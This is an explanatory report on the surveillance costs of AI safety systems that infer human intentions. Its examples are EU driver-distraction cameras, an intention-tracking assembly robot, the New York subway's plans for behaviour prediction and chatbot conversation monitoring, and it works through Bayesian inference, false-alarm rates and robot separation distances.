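# Surveillance costs of AI safety systems that infer human intentions

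## What are intention-inferring safety systems, and what can they cost the people they watch?

An intention-inferring safety system observes people, estimates what they are trying to do or about to do, and acts on that estimate to prevent harm. The estimating step is called intention inference, intent recognition or intent detection. It relies on outward signals, such as where someone looks, how a hand moves, how loud a voice is, or what a person types. Carmakers, robotics laboratories, transit agencies and AI companies have all taken up some version of the idea. These versions differ considerably in how developed they are and in what happens to the people they flag.

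Most of the people under observation were never going to cause harm. They still lose privacy, control over their data, and freedom in how they behave, and they bear the burden of false alarms. Together, these are called the surveillance cost.

### Four cases

Since 7 July 2026, every new passenger car sold in the European Union has had to carry a system that tracks the driver's eyes, according to Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face*. *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) also describes such monitoring as standard equipment. A driver monitoring system uses sensors in the vehicle, usually a camera facing the driver, to estimate attention, drowsiness or impairment. If the driver looks down towards the lap or the centre console for too long, the car gives a warning.

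*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that shares a table with a person assembling electrical connectors. The team built it at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and ten people tried it. The person lines up the two halves of a connector at any of four spots, in any order, and the robot pushes them together. The robot isn't told the order, so its software infers from the movement of the person's hand which spot comes next. It also infers whether the person is reaching for the robot to guide it by hand after a failed push.

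New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subways and buses, has asked technology companies for ways to "detect and predict unsafe or anomalous behaviors" on a network of more than 15,000 cameras (*AI Video Analytics for Forbidden Objects, Unattended Items, Unsafe Behaviors*, 2025). The request was for information only and carried no contract. The agency's security chief, Michael Kemper, had already spoken of "predictive prevention", with automated alerts to the police about people acting irrationally (Gothamist, *MTA wants AI to flag 'problematic behavior' in NYC subways*, 2025). Researchers are also working on predicting violence from video. In *Can We Anticipate Violence?* (2026), Penchala, Mujawar and colleagues trained a model on clips that stop before a violent incident starts.

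The last case involves monitoring conversations rather than camera footage. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how automated tools search ChatGPT users' conversations for signs that someone is planning violence. Trained staff read what the tools flag and can close the account. If they see an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

### Actions, states, emotions and intentions

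People who discuss these systems often run together four tasks that ask for different amounts of data and rest on evidence of different strength.

Systems that detect visible actions report what is already happening. *Vi-SAFE* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that finds the people in surveillance video and classifies the footage as violent or non-violent. It was right 88% of the time on a standard collection of clips. Anyone can find its mistakes by watching the same clips, because any violence is visible in the footage.

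State detection estimates a person's present condition, such as drowsiness or distraction, without estimating a goal. Drowsiness isn't directly visible, and a closed eyelid in a single frame is probably a blink, so the software has to track the eyes over time and infer drowsiness from what it measures. Carscoops reports complaints from car reviewers that the systems mistake normal blinking and ordinary head movements for drowsiness. The European distraction warning is also state detection, although it stays close to a visible action, because the camera measures where the eyes point and the system infers distraction from that. A driver whose eyes are on the road may still be thinking about something else. The car in the opening case therefore infers no intention, though the same gaze data could be used to predict that the driver is about to turn.

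Inferring an emotion is harder still, since the same outward behaviour can go with opposite feelings. Gallo's doctoral dissertation on violence detection aboard buses found that joyful celebrations were among the events that caused trouble in real service. To tell delight from fury, a system needs faces and voices as well as movement, and even then its answer can be checked against little except what the person reports feeling. Whether a system infers emotions also matters legally. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data (measurements of a person's body or behaviour) counts as emotion recognition, but detecting fatigue or merely noticing a frown does not.

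An inference about intention can draw on all of this, but it also needs a list of goals the person might have and some knowledge of the surroundings. *Real-Time Human-Robot Interaction Intent Detection Using RGB-based Pose and Emotion Cues* (2025), for example, uses readings of posture and emotion to estimate whether someone means to interact with a robot, so a mistake about the emotion can become a mistake about the intention. Intentions also pose their own difficulty because people change their minds. In one episode that Huang and colleagues describe, a participant thought a push had failed and reached for the robot, then saw that nothing was wrong and withdrew the hand. The software had estimated the intention correctly, but a moment later the participant no longer had that intention.

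The evidence is thinnest for predicting attacks. Penchala and colleagues state that they do not aim to infer "latent human intent", only to find out whether cues before an incident give evidence of near-term risk. Still, a forecast of violence is an estimate of what somebody is about to do, and a guard who received it would treat it as one. Their best model classed 91% of test clips correctly, compared with the 88% that Chang and colleagues reported for fights in progress. These figures do not show that prediction is easier than detection, because the two teams used different clips and the prediction test leaves out the hardest people to classify. Its "normal" clips show calm behaviour, without confrontation or shouting, while its "risky" clips all come from the run-up to real or filmed violence. An argument that gets loud but ends without violence fits neither group. The test therefore shows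 that the model can tell tense scenes from calm ones, but not whether it can tell which tense scenes will turn violent.

The evidence for longer-range prediction is no stronger. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies and judged 31 of them to be at high risk of bias. Only three tested a model on data outside the original sample. Most of these models used people's records to predict violence months or years ahead, so the review is only indirect evidence about a camera above a subway platform.

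The order from action to intention is only rough. Predicting which of a few spots a hand will reach for may well be easier than reading anger in a stranger's face, because the list of possible goals is short and complete, and the prediction can be checked within seconds, when the hand arrives. There is no such list for a passenger on a platform, and if the police step in before a suspected attack, nobody finds out whether it would have happened.

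### From sensor to intervention

All four cases follow the same five steps. A sensor records the person. Software reduces the recording to features, the few quantities the system will use. A model turns the features into an estimate, often a probability. A threshold converts the estimate into a yes or a no, and a yes triggers an intervention.

Two cameras film the assembly robot's workspace, one from above the table and one from the side, so that if something blocks one camera's view of the hand, the other can still capture it. The software finds the person's skeleton in the images and tracks the position of the right wrist thirty times a second. It uses the wrist's path to compute the probability that the person is reaching for each of the four assembly spots, the area where loose parts lie, and the robot's gripper. If the probability for one assembly spot stays above 0.8 for at least two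 seconds, the software registers that the person is aligning a part there and queues a push. It treats a shorter peak as a hand on its way somewhere else.

The robot uses a separate threshold to infer that a person is reaching for its gripper. The estimated probability must stay above 0.9 for more than half a second. The robot then stops avoiding the hand and moves towards it. If the estimate is wrong, the robot may approach someone who doesn't want to cooperate, which one participant described as "unsafe". Huang and colleagues therefore added a second check that makes the robot back off if the hand turns out to be heading for one of the other places.

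A system can use much less than its sensors capture, because feature extraction discards most of the recording. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), a person steers a robot from a distance, and the software keeps only stretches of gaze in which the eye moves more slowly than 30 degrees a second for at least a tenth of a second. It discards faster jumps, which carry no useful information because vision is suppressed during them. Similarly, the assembly robot's cameras film the whole person, although it needs only the wrist.

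In the other three cases the chain looks like this:

| Link | European driver warning | Video model of Penchala and colleagues | Conversation monitoring at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Camera facing the driver | Video with sound | Users' messages and account behaviour |
| Features | Direction of gaze | Face images, sound patterns, 12 measures of body movement | Signals from classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists |
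| Estimate | How long the eyes have rested on the lower cabin | Probability that the clip is risky | Whether the user may carry out violence |
| Threshold | 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more | Probability of 0.5 | Staff judgement: a serious breach of the rules for a ban, imminent and credible risk for a referral |
| Intervention | Visual signal with sound or vibration | None, as a research model | Closed account or notice to the police |

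Only the chatbot company has people review automated flags before any intervention. It says this is because automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

### Measuring the errors

Wherever the designers set the threshold, the system will produce some false positives and some false negatives. A false positive is an alarm about someone who was not going to take the action, or was not in the state, that the system looks for. A false negative is a case the system should have caught but missed. Lowering the threshold generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

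Penchala and colleagues used a small test set of 91 clips, 62 risky and 29 normal. The published rates imply that the best model flagged 59 clips correctly and 5 wrongly (false positives), and missed 3 risky ones (false negatives). Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, was therefore 59 out of 64, or 92%.

That figure depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the predicted event is among all the cases observed. In the test, 62 of the 91 clips were risky, or 68%, a far higher share than in any subway station. If only 10 of 1,000 clips were risky and the model erred at the same rates, it would catch nine or ten of the risky clips. It would also flag 5 in every 29 of the 990 normal ones, or about 171 false alarms. The positive predictive value would drop to roughly 5%.

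In 2024, New York used scanners to search subway passengers for weapons. Martine (2026) reports in *MTA Explores How to Use AI to Monitor Thousands of Cameras* that more than 3,000 searches found 12 knives and no guns, and produced over 100 false positives. At best, about one alarm in nine was correct, even though the scanners only had to detect objects, not infer intentions. Carder (2026) reports in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that a detection system in one school district identified six real firearms, while a similar one elsewhere mistook a bag of chips for a weapon, which led to a police response.

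### What the watched person loses

Surveillance cost has six parts.

- Collection is the recording itself, which in the New York subway would take in close to 4 million riders a day in order to find a few.
- Secondary inference means learning something from safety data that the safety task did not need, such as a driver's identity or state of health from a camera installed to catch distraction.
- Reuse, also called function creep, is the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the one that justified it; as Martine recounts, Amnesty International found in 2021 that New York police could put images from more than 15,000 cameras into facial recognition software.
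- Changed behaviour is what follows when people avoid lawful but unusual conduct because a machine might flag it, a prospect that led the Legal Aid lawyer Jerome Greco to ask whether the city would be "policing people for being strange".
- Wrong alarms burden people who have done nothing, and the burden grows with the intervention, from an irritating chime to a confrontation with armed officers.
- Lost choice is the inability to refuse: under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), drivers can switch the distraction warning off but it returns at the next start, and a subway rider would have no switch.

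Reducing false alarms can require data that makes people easier to identify. When Penchala and colleagues gave their software only body movement, which reveals comparatively little about who a person is, it wrongly flagged 12 of the 29 normal clips. Adding faces and sound reduced that number to 5. In this small test, most of the improvement seems to have come from faces, the most identifying of the three signals. One of the face-only models also made only 5 false alarms, though it missed 5 risky clips while the full combination missed 3.

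## How does a system turn gaze, movement and voice into a prediction?

Software that infers a goal usually starts from a list of things the person might be trying to do. For each goal on the list, it calculates how likely the observed behaviour would be if that were the goal, and then shifts probability towards the goals that fit best. The arithmetic comes from Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability:

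P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The vertical bar means "given". P(goal), the prior, is the probability of a goal before the person has done anything. P(behaviour | goal), the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that goal would behave as the sensors recorded. ∝ means "is proportional to". The software multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every goal, then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

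### Two bins and three glances

In a hypothetical example, a worker at a bench may reach for bin A or bin B, and a nearby robot has to keep out of the way. The two bins are equally likely at the start, so the prior odds on A are 1 to 1. Each glance falls on A with probability 0.7 if the worker wants a part from A, and with probability 0.4 if the part is in B, since people also look at things they don't intend to pick up. Each glance at A therefore multiplies the odds on A by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Three glances at A raise the odds to 1.75³, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 84%.

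Now suppose the employer has logged this worker's past reaches, and the worker picked A in 80% of them. The prior odds become 4 to 1, and the same three glances raise them to 21 to 1, or about 96%. Without the log, the software would need six glances at A to reach that probability, so a personal record makes the prediction more accurate from the same glances, or equally accurate sooner.

The log improves accuracy overall but lowers it when the worker wants B. If every glance that misses A falls on B, and the software names the likelier bin after three glances, it would be right on 76% of reaches using the glances alone and 82% using the log as well. Always naming A, with no camera, would score 80%. But on the reaches where the worker wants B, adding the log cuts accuracy from 65% to 22%, because all three glances must now fall on B to outweigh the worker's habit of choosing A. The robot is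 most likely to move into the worker's path on these reaches.

The calculation also treats each glance as independent evidence. If the eye tracker counts one long look as three glances, the software reports a probability of 84% instead of 64%, the correct figure for a single glance.

### Where the likelihoods come from

A working system needs a rule that gives probabilities like 0.7 and 0.4 for any action and any goal. Researchers usually assume that people choose actions with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where value measures how well an action serves the goal and β measures how reliably people take the better action. This assumption is called Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics.

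*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) applies the assumption to a robot that shares a set of tasks with a person. Value depends on the person's distance from each task, so a step toward a task counts as evidence that it is the person's goal. If β is zero, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so the robot can't infer the goal from behaviour. As β grows without limit, the person almost always takes the best action.

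The choice of β strongly affects how confident the prediction is. Suppose the worker wants bin A, and a movement towards A would leave the hand 30 cm from A, while a movement towards B would leave it 50 cm from A. If value is minus the remaining distance and β is 0.05 per centimetre, the 20 cm difference makes the movement towards A 2.7 times as likely as the movement towards B, or 73% against 27%. Doubling β changes the split to 88% against 12%. If the bins are placed symmetrically and the prior odds are even, the software would also give bin A a probability of 73% or 88%, depending on β, after seeing one movement towards it. A β that is too high for a hesitant worker therefore makes the prediction overconfident.

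The formula has some support as a first approximation. According to *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), researchers have used it to explain how people bet and what holds their attention in advertisements. It also has a theoretical basis, since someone who starts out indifferent and can put only limited effort into finding the best action will choose this way, with β representing the effort. Its best-known flaw, which goes back to a 1960 objection by the economist Gérard Debreu, concerns irrelevant alternatives. If a worker has no preference between A and B, the formula gives each a probability of one half. Adding a second bin of A's parts beside the first lowers B's probability to a third, although the worker's needs haven't changed.

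A more practical limit is that the formula allows only for random slips. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes it as able to account for "non-systematic deviations from optimality". Those would include a hand wobbling on its way to the bin, but not a worker with a stiff shoulder taking the same detour on every reach.

Two lines of research try to do better. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people as planners with limited effort, who think a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. Such a person may set off in a poor direction because they planned too little, so a bad first move counts less against the true goal. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) proposes fitting β to each individual's past behaviour, then using it to infer the goal from the first part of a later movement. The paper did not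 yet have human data for that test. The approach would also require a record of how directly each person acts, in addition to which bin they prefer, and an employer might well be able to tell from it that somebody is slowing down.

The software can't identify the true goal if it is missing from the list. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so if the worker reaches for a phone, the software will still split 100% between bin A and bin B. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a model that adds goals as it observes actions. In its example, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. When the block *i* goes on top of *n*, the model adds "pink" as a possible goal, but the next move, *t* on *p*, doesn't fit that word. Outside a word game, the model would need a source of possible goals other than a dictionary.

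### Following a hand thirty times a second

The assembly robot that Huang and colleagues built uses a Bayesian filter. It applies Bayes' rule to the position of the person's right wrist in each video frame, and the result becomes the prior for the next frame.

Before each new frame, the software allows for the possibility that the person has changed their mind. Every goal keeps 99% of its probability and gives up 1%, which the other goals share equally. With five goals (four assembly spots and the area for loose parts), each of the other four receives a quarter of that 1%. At thirty frames a second, this assumes that an intention lasts 3.3 seconds on average. The transfer also prevents any goal from being ruled out. Suppose the software is almost certain about one spot and the hand then sets off for another. If each new frame favours the new spot by two to one, the new spot becomes more probable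 than the old one after about eight frames, or roughly a quarter of a second. Without the transfer, a long run of evidence for the old spot could take an equally long run to undo.

The likelihood comes from a simple model of reaching:

next position = current position + α × (goal − current position) + noise

Here α is the wrist's speed, multiplied by the time between frames and divided by the distance to the goal. The predicted movement is therefore straight towards the goal at the hand's present speed. A hand moving at 0.6 metres a second covers 2 cm between frames, so the software calculates where those 2 cm would put the wrist for each possible goal and compares each predicted position with the measured one. The likelihood follows a bell curve, falling off as the exponential of minus the squared distance between the two positions. The noise setting therefore has much the same effect as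 β.

When Huang and colleagues anchored each prediction in this version of the calculation to the exact measured position, the prediction errors became unrealistically small and the probabilities changed too much with every movement, so they tied the predictions less closely to the measured position. They also made the noise grow with distance from the goal whenever the wrist moves slower than 0.2 metres a second, since a slow hand far from its target gives little indication of where it is going.

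The tracking is hierarchical because the software estimates intentions at more than one level. The lower level estimates which place the hand is heading for, and the upper level estimates whether the person wants to work alone or to guide the robot by hand after a failed push. To update the upper level, the software averages how well each place explains the wrist's movement, weighted by the current probabilities. The upper level's probabilities then weight those at the lower level. If there is a 90% chance that the person is working alone, and an 80% chance of the upper-left spot if they are, the upper-left spot gets 72% overall. Once the software infers that the person wants to guide the robot, it replaces the upper level with a check on whether that inference was right.

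When the person pushes on the robot with more than 20 newtons of force, the robot gives way and the software stops tracking intentions, because the person now has full control. When the force drops below 3 newtons for more than 1.5 seconds, the robot treats this as a release and pushes the parts together.

The waiting times reduce how far ahead the system can predict. The robot waits two seconds before queuing a push, and by then the hand is normally already at the spot. The robot treats the alignment as finished only when the probability falls below 0.25. This is closer to recognising a task in progress than to forecasting one. When a hand is reaching towards the gripper, the robot waits only half a second, so it can start to approach before contact, but it also makes more mistakes (an average of 0.86 false detections per trial in the full system).

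The second check is meant to limit the effect of those mistakes. In trials with at least one false detection, people using the full system spent an average of 9 joules pushing the robot, against 20 joules with a version that lacked the check. But the standard errors were about 7 and 10 joules, so chance could account for the difference. The participants' ratings are better evidence. People scored the full system significantly higher on understanding how they wanted to interact with it.

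Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their list of intentions is fixed in advance. They suggest that large language models or vision-language models might one day supply new intentions from context, in settings where nobody can list them beforehand.

### Models that learn from recordings

A designer can also train a neural network on examples instead of modeling reaching explicitly. Engineers record people at work, label each recording with the goal the person turned out to have, and train the network to predict that label from the early part of the recording. Huang and colleagues mention the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, as one such method. An LSTM reads a recording frame by frame and partly rewrites a running summary at each step. A transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, compares frames with one another directly, so it can use a glance from two seconds ago together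 with the hand's current position. A graph neural network can treat the body as a set of connected joints and pass information along the connections.

*Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (Yusuf, Nasir and Khan, 2026) lists all three types among the methods researchers have tried for robots working beside people. In the final step, the network usually gives each goal a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as before, but the scores come from training rather than from a stated account of what people value.

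With a network, designers don't have to assume that hands travel in straight lines. The network may detect a slight turn of the shoulders before a reach, or a detour that many workers take. But it needs far more recordings, and Yusuf and colleagues note that camera-based methods often have trouble with situations unlike those in the training data. Labelling the recordings also takes work. One project in their survey avoided this by having software group similar movements, using a technique that lines up slow and fast versions of the same motion.

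A learned model also picks up a prior from its training data, even if nobody sets one. If the workers in the recordings took parts from bin A 80% of the time, the network's predictions will tend to be skewed towards A for everybody, including a new colleague whose job mostly involves B. Deleting the workers' individual logs after training wouldn't remove that skew.

### What gaze, movement and voice each contribute

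Gaze is usually the earliest signal, because people look at an object before they reach for it. *GEAR* (2025) describes a robot that fetches whichever part the person is looking at, and puts the typical time between look and grasp at about 600 milliseconds.

*Gaze Prompts* (2026) found that gaze led action by longer in demonstrations recorded for training a robot. Gaze settled on the next object a median of 1,667 milliseconds before the robot's gripper closed, across 1,194 cases. It settled on the place where the object would go 933 milliseconds before the gripper opened, across 1,093 cases. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 600 milliseconds, because *Gaze Prompts* counted from the start of the last steady look, and the 1,667 milliseconds can include time when the eyes were already guiding the arm's reach. The 933 milliseconds are a cleaner measure of anticipation, since the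 object had not yet reached its destination when the look began.

Earlier predictions can be less accurate. In a part of the same study that involved a moving ball, forecasts of the ball's arrival that started when the gaze settled were off by an average of 420 pixels, compared with 118 for those that started when the arm began to move. These forecasts were of a ball's path, not a person's choice, but a similar trade-off applies to predicting goals because a system that waits sees more behaviour.

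Gaze can mislead a system because people also look at things they don't want. Someone may glance at a part to check that it is still there, and a robot that treats the glance as a request will bring it over. The direction of a hand movement becomes clear later but is harder to misread, since a hand that is most of the way to one bin is unlikely to be heading for the other. Some researchers try to predict movement earlier by measuring muscle activity through electrodes, but Yusuf and colleagues report that noise limits how well such sensors work in practice.

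Voice has no comparable lead time. People can state their goal outright, which leaves little to infer. Yusuf and colleagues, for example, mention voice commands as a way for workers to direct robots. Loudness and tone are more ambiguous because they can suggest that someone is angry or stressed without indicating what the person will do or when. Penchala and colleagues used sound this way, as one of several signs that a scene might turn violent.

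Yusuf and colleagues would go further and have a factory robot consider a worker's mood and aggression. Their proposal, which they tested in simulation, uses three circles around the worker. The smallest covers the space needed for the task, the next covers the reach of fully stretched arms, and the largest covers the area the worker would take up in a fall. A robot that always stays outside the largest circle is safe without predicting anything, but it has less room to work. Estimates of the worker's emotional state would help it decide when a smaller circle is enough. Reading emotions therefore mainly gives the robot more room, since it could be safe just by keeping its distance.

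### The European distraction warning

The warning system in new European cars also tracks gaze, but it detects the driver's state rather than an intention. It therefore needs only a map of the cabin and a timer, not a list of goals, a prior or a model of how drivers act on their plans.

Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590 sets the technical requirements for the technology, which it calls Advanced Driver Distraction Warning. The requirements have applied to new vehicle types since July 2024, and the July 2026 deadline for all new vehicles covers vans as well as cars, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Makers of vehicles built in small series or for special purposes get two more years under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026). The rules do not require a particular technology, but in practice carmakers use a camera, which sits behind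 the steering wheel, according to the French government's information site Service Public.

The European Commission divides the driver's field of view into three areas, measured from a standard eye position. Area 1 covers the roof and the parts of the cabin more than 55 degrees to either side of straight ahead. Area 2 covers the windscreen and windows, plus a 10-degree margin around them. Area 3 covers everything more than 30 degrees below eye level that is outside the other two areas, including the driver's lap and much of the centre console. The system is required to give a warning only for a long look into Area 3. By default, a driver who stares out of a side window, or at a phone mounted high on the windscreen, doesn't trigger one.

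| | From 20 km/h | From 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Longest look at Area 3 before a warning | 6 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Limit in conditions the manufacturer has declared difficult | 7.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Distance the car covers at that speed during the longest normal look | 33 metres | 49 metres |

These limits are lenient by the standard of some research. A literature review published by the European Commission cites a 2006 study by Klauer and colleagues that set the threshold at more than two seconds of looking away from the road in any six-second period, though the reviewers wanted further research to validate it. Three one-second looks at a phone within six seconds would exceed that threshold without necessarily triggering the European warning. Manufacturers decide how brief an upward glance must be for the timer to keep running, but they must set that limit at 50 milliseconds or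 more.

The off switch disables either the warning or the whole system, depending on the manufacturer, and resets at each start. Switching off only the warning stops the beeping, but the system keeps measuring, which matters to anyone who objects to the camera.

Two clauses limit what the distraction warning system may do with its data. It has to work without biometric data that identify anyone in the vehicle, so it may use a camera but not recognise the driver. It may also continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, within a closed-loop system, meaning one that doesn't pass the data outside. The ban on identification makes the system less accurate, because it can't recognise a driver's face and load a record of that person's habits, as the bin software did with the worker's log. It may still adapt its warnings to earlier events and to the driver's behaviour, and it gets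 up to a minute of driving to calibrate itself. The clauses don't cover other features that use the same camera, so limits on those have to come from elsewhere, such as general data protection law.

The German broadcaster n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) reported that even data protection advocates were satisfied, while people testing the cars found the beeping annoying. The approval test may help explain the annoyance. Manufacturers must design their systems to minimise false alarms in real driving, but the official spot check counts only missed warnings.

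For that check, a test driver looks at up to 14 places in the cabin, such as the lap, the gear shifter and the infotainment display, at a lower and a higher speed. The warning must come within 6.5 seconds at the lower speed and 4 seconds at the higher one, including half a second for measurement error. The test needs only one driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair and sits with their eyes close to the standard position, although the manufacturer may choose to allow more variety. The car fails if it misses the same look in the first round and in both re-tests. A system that missed one long look in ten at random would still pass about 97% of the time.

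The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) justifies the re-tests on the ground that human behaviour "always has a level of uncertainty". Besides the spot check, manufacturers must submit results from repeated tests with human drivers, state how many took part and who they were, and show that the system works for a representative part of the driving population. The full list of signals that the system uses goes only to the approval authority and its testing service, and drivers have no right under these rules to see it.

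The approach is spreading beyond the EU. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), countries in the UN's vehicle regulation forum voted 35 to 0 in March 2026 for a regulation based on the European one.

The European Commission also plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027 covering repeated short distractions, drivers' body movements, and cognitive distraction, in which a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. The European Transport Safety Council argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that current eye tracking can't detect cognitive distraction. A system that tried would have to infer the driver's mental state from indirect signs, and would probably need to measure more than gaze direction.

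## How much harm do these systems prevent?

A correct prediction gives a safety system more time to react. If a robot's software detects half a second early that a worker is about to walk towards it, the robot can start braking that much sooner. Safety engineers assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so the worker would cover 0.8 metres in that half second. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in the same time.

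The extra time prevents harm only if somebody or something uses it, for example if the robot brakes, the driver looks up, or a dispatcher tells the driver to stop and sleep. If accidents fall after a company installs such a system, the cause could be the prediction, the alarm, coaching by a supervisor or fear of discipline. Injuries are also too rare to count in a short trial, so researchers usually measure distances, risky manoeuvres or drowsy episodes instead. There is fairly good evidence that monitoring changes these, but much weaker evidence that it prevents injuries. Penchala and colleagues' video model for predicting violence doesn't trigger any intervention, so it has no effect to measure yet.

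### How far a robot must stay from a person

Where no fence separates people from a robot, the robot can use speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before the gap gets too small. Engineers call the smallest permitted gap the protective separation distance, S_p, and calculate it by adding six terms:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

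The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. Most of the specification's requirements are now part of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, according to the introduction to ISO's *Robotics* (2025). The formula now has its own annex, Annex L, which anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026).

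In the table's example, a robot arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second. It takes 0.15 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. The reaction time, braking rate and 0.25-metre margin match the settings Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used for their robot in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*.

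| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.88 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot travels before it starts braking | 0.15 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.20 m |
| C | How far a body part can get into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it | 0.25 m, including both Z terms |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | |
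| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | |
| S_p | Total | 1.48 m |

The person's walking makes up about 60% of the total distance. In a worked example in *Safe physical HRI* (2019), it seems to account for 0.85 of 1.17 metres. Most people near a robot aren't walking straight at it, so good prediction could in principle remove much of this distance. A reliable half-second warning would shrink the gap in the table from 1.48 to 0.68 metres.

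Some of that saving doesn't require inferring what anyone intends to do. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) explains that the assumed speeds apply where sensors can't measure how fast the person is moving. The assumed speed is 1.6 metres per second when the person is more than half a metre away and 2.0 when they are closer. Measuring the person's speed can therefore justify a smaller gap when they are moving slowly.

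Ordinary wear can also add at least as much to the required distance between a robot and a person as prediction removes. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which weaker brakes, a reaction 60 milliseconds slower and less accurate sensing together add 0.956 metres, with the brakes alone adding 0.70 metres. A robot 2 metres from a person would then be 0.86 metres too close. The owner of such a robot might gain more from checking its brakes than from predicting what the workers will do.

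### Can a prediction replace the stop?

The current standard probably doesn't allow a predictor to take over the job of stopping the robot. Besides the distance formula, ISO 10218-2 has a binding Annex C that sets the minimum reliability of each safety function. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2011 edition generally required "performance level d", which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A predictor responsible for stopping the robot would presumably have to meet the level Annex C sets for that function.

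Intention inference is far less reliable than a performance level requires. Huang and colleagues' assembly robot wrongly detected a reach for its gripper nearly once per trial. The comparison is loose, because a performance level concerns faults in the control system, while a false detection is a wrong estimate from equipment that is working normally. But even a small error rate matters when people approach a robot often. Suppose a designer cuts the distance between a robot and workers by 0.8 metres because a predictor gives half a second of warning, and the predictor misses one approach in a hundred. If workers walk up to the robot 200 times a shift, the robot will be 0.8 metres too close about twice a shift.

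A robot that predicts people's movements can also have a stop that doesn't depend on the prediction. StandICT.eu, a European project on technical standards, describes a test for controllers that may predict where the person and the robot will move. The test uses a high-speed camera to check whether the controller keeps the required distance in situations that the risk assessment identified as hazardous. The controller that Parma and colleagues designed brakes as hard as possible whenever it can't compute a safe movement.

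The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which becomes binding on 20 January 2027 according to *Standards and Safety* (2026), also allows machine learning in safety components. *Embodied AI* (2025) points out that the regulation mentions machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers can sell safety components of this kind that use machine learning, but only after an outside body has assessed them.

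Designers can use data about people's movements to avoid unnecessary stops and leave the necessary ones to a simpler device. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a system in which a laser scanner stops the robot when anyone enters the protective zone. Separate cameras track where people spend their time, and engineers use heatmaps of this data to redraw the zones so that the robot stops less often or the cell takes up less space. The scanner would protect the workers just as well without the cameras.

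### What the robot trials measured

If a separate device already guarantees the stop, prediction can mainly improve productivity, which is mostly what researchers have measured. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) had people do a task with two versions of a robot, an adaptive one that planned its movements around the person and one that took the shortest path. With the adaptive version, people finished 5.57% faster, the distance between person and robot was 15.1% greater, and participants reported feeling safer.

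Those results don't show how much the prediction contributed, because a robot that simply kept out of the way might have achieved some of the same improvement. The extra distance is encouraging, but injuries depend on the moments when the robot and person are closest, and a larger typical gap is weak evidence that those moments became safer.

Newer controllers have saved far more time, at least in simulation. The conventional method limits a robot to speeds at which it could still stop in time if the person walked straight at it. With the settings Parma and colleagues used, that limit is just under 0.6 metres per second when the person is a metre away, and the robot must stop when the person is within about half a metre. Their own controller measures how the person is speeding up or slowing down and predicts the distance between the person and the robot over the time the robot would need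 to brake.

In a simulation lasting a little over four hours, the conventional method completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task, about one every six minutes. One predictive version completed 994, about one every 15 seconds, but the robot arm strayed far from its planned path and could hit other equipment in a real factory. Another version, which limits how far the arm can stray, cut the average path error by 63% in simulation and by roughly half on a real robot.

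The simulation tested every controller against the same recording of human movement, whereas a real person might have stepped back from a robot that kept moving nearby, or stopped trusting it. Parma and colleagues also measured laps and path accuracy, not injuries. Their software extrapolates movement over a fraction of a second and has no list of goals, so its success is a reason to measure motion closely but not evidence that inferring intentions helps.

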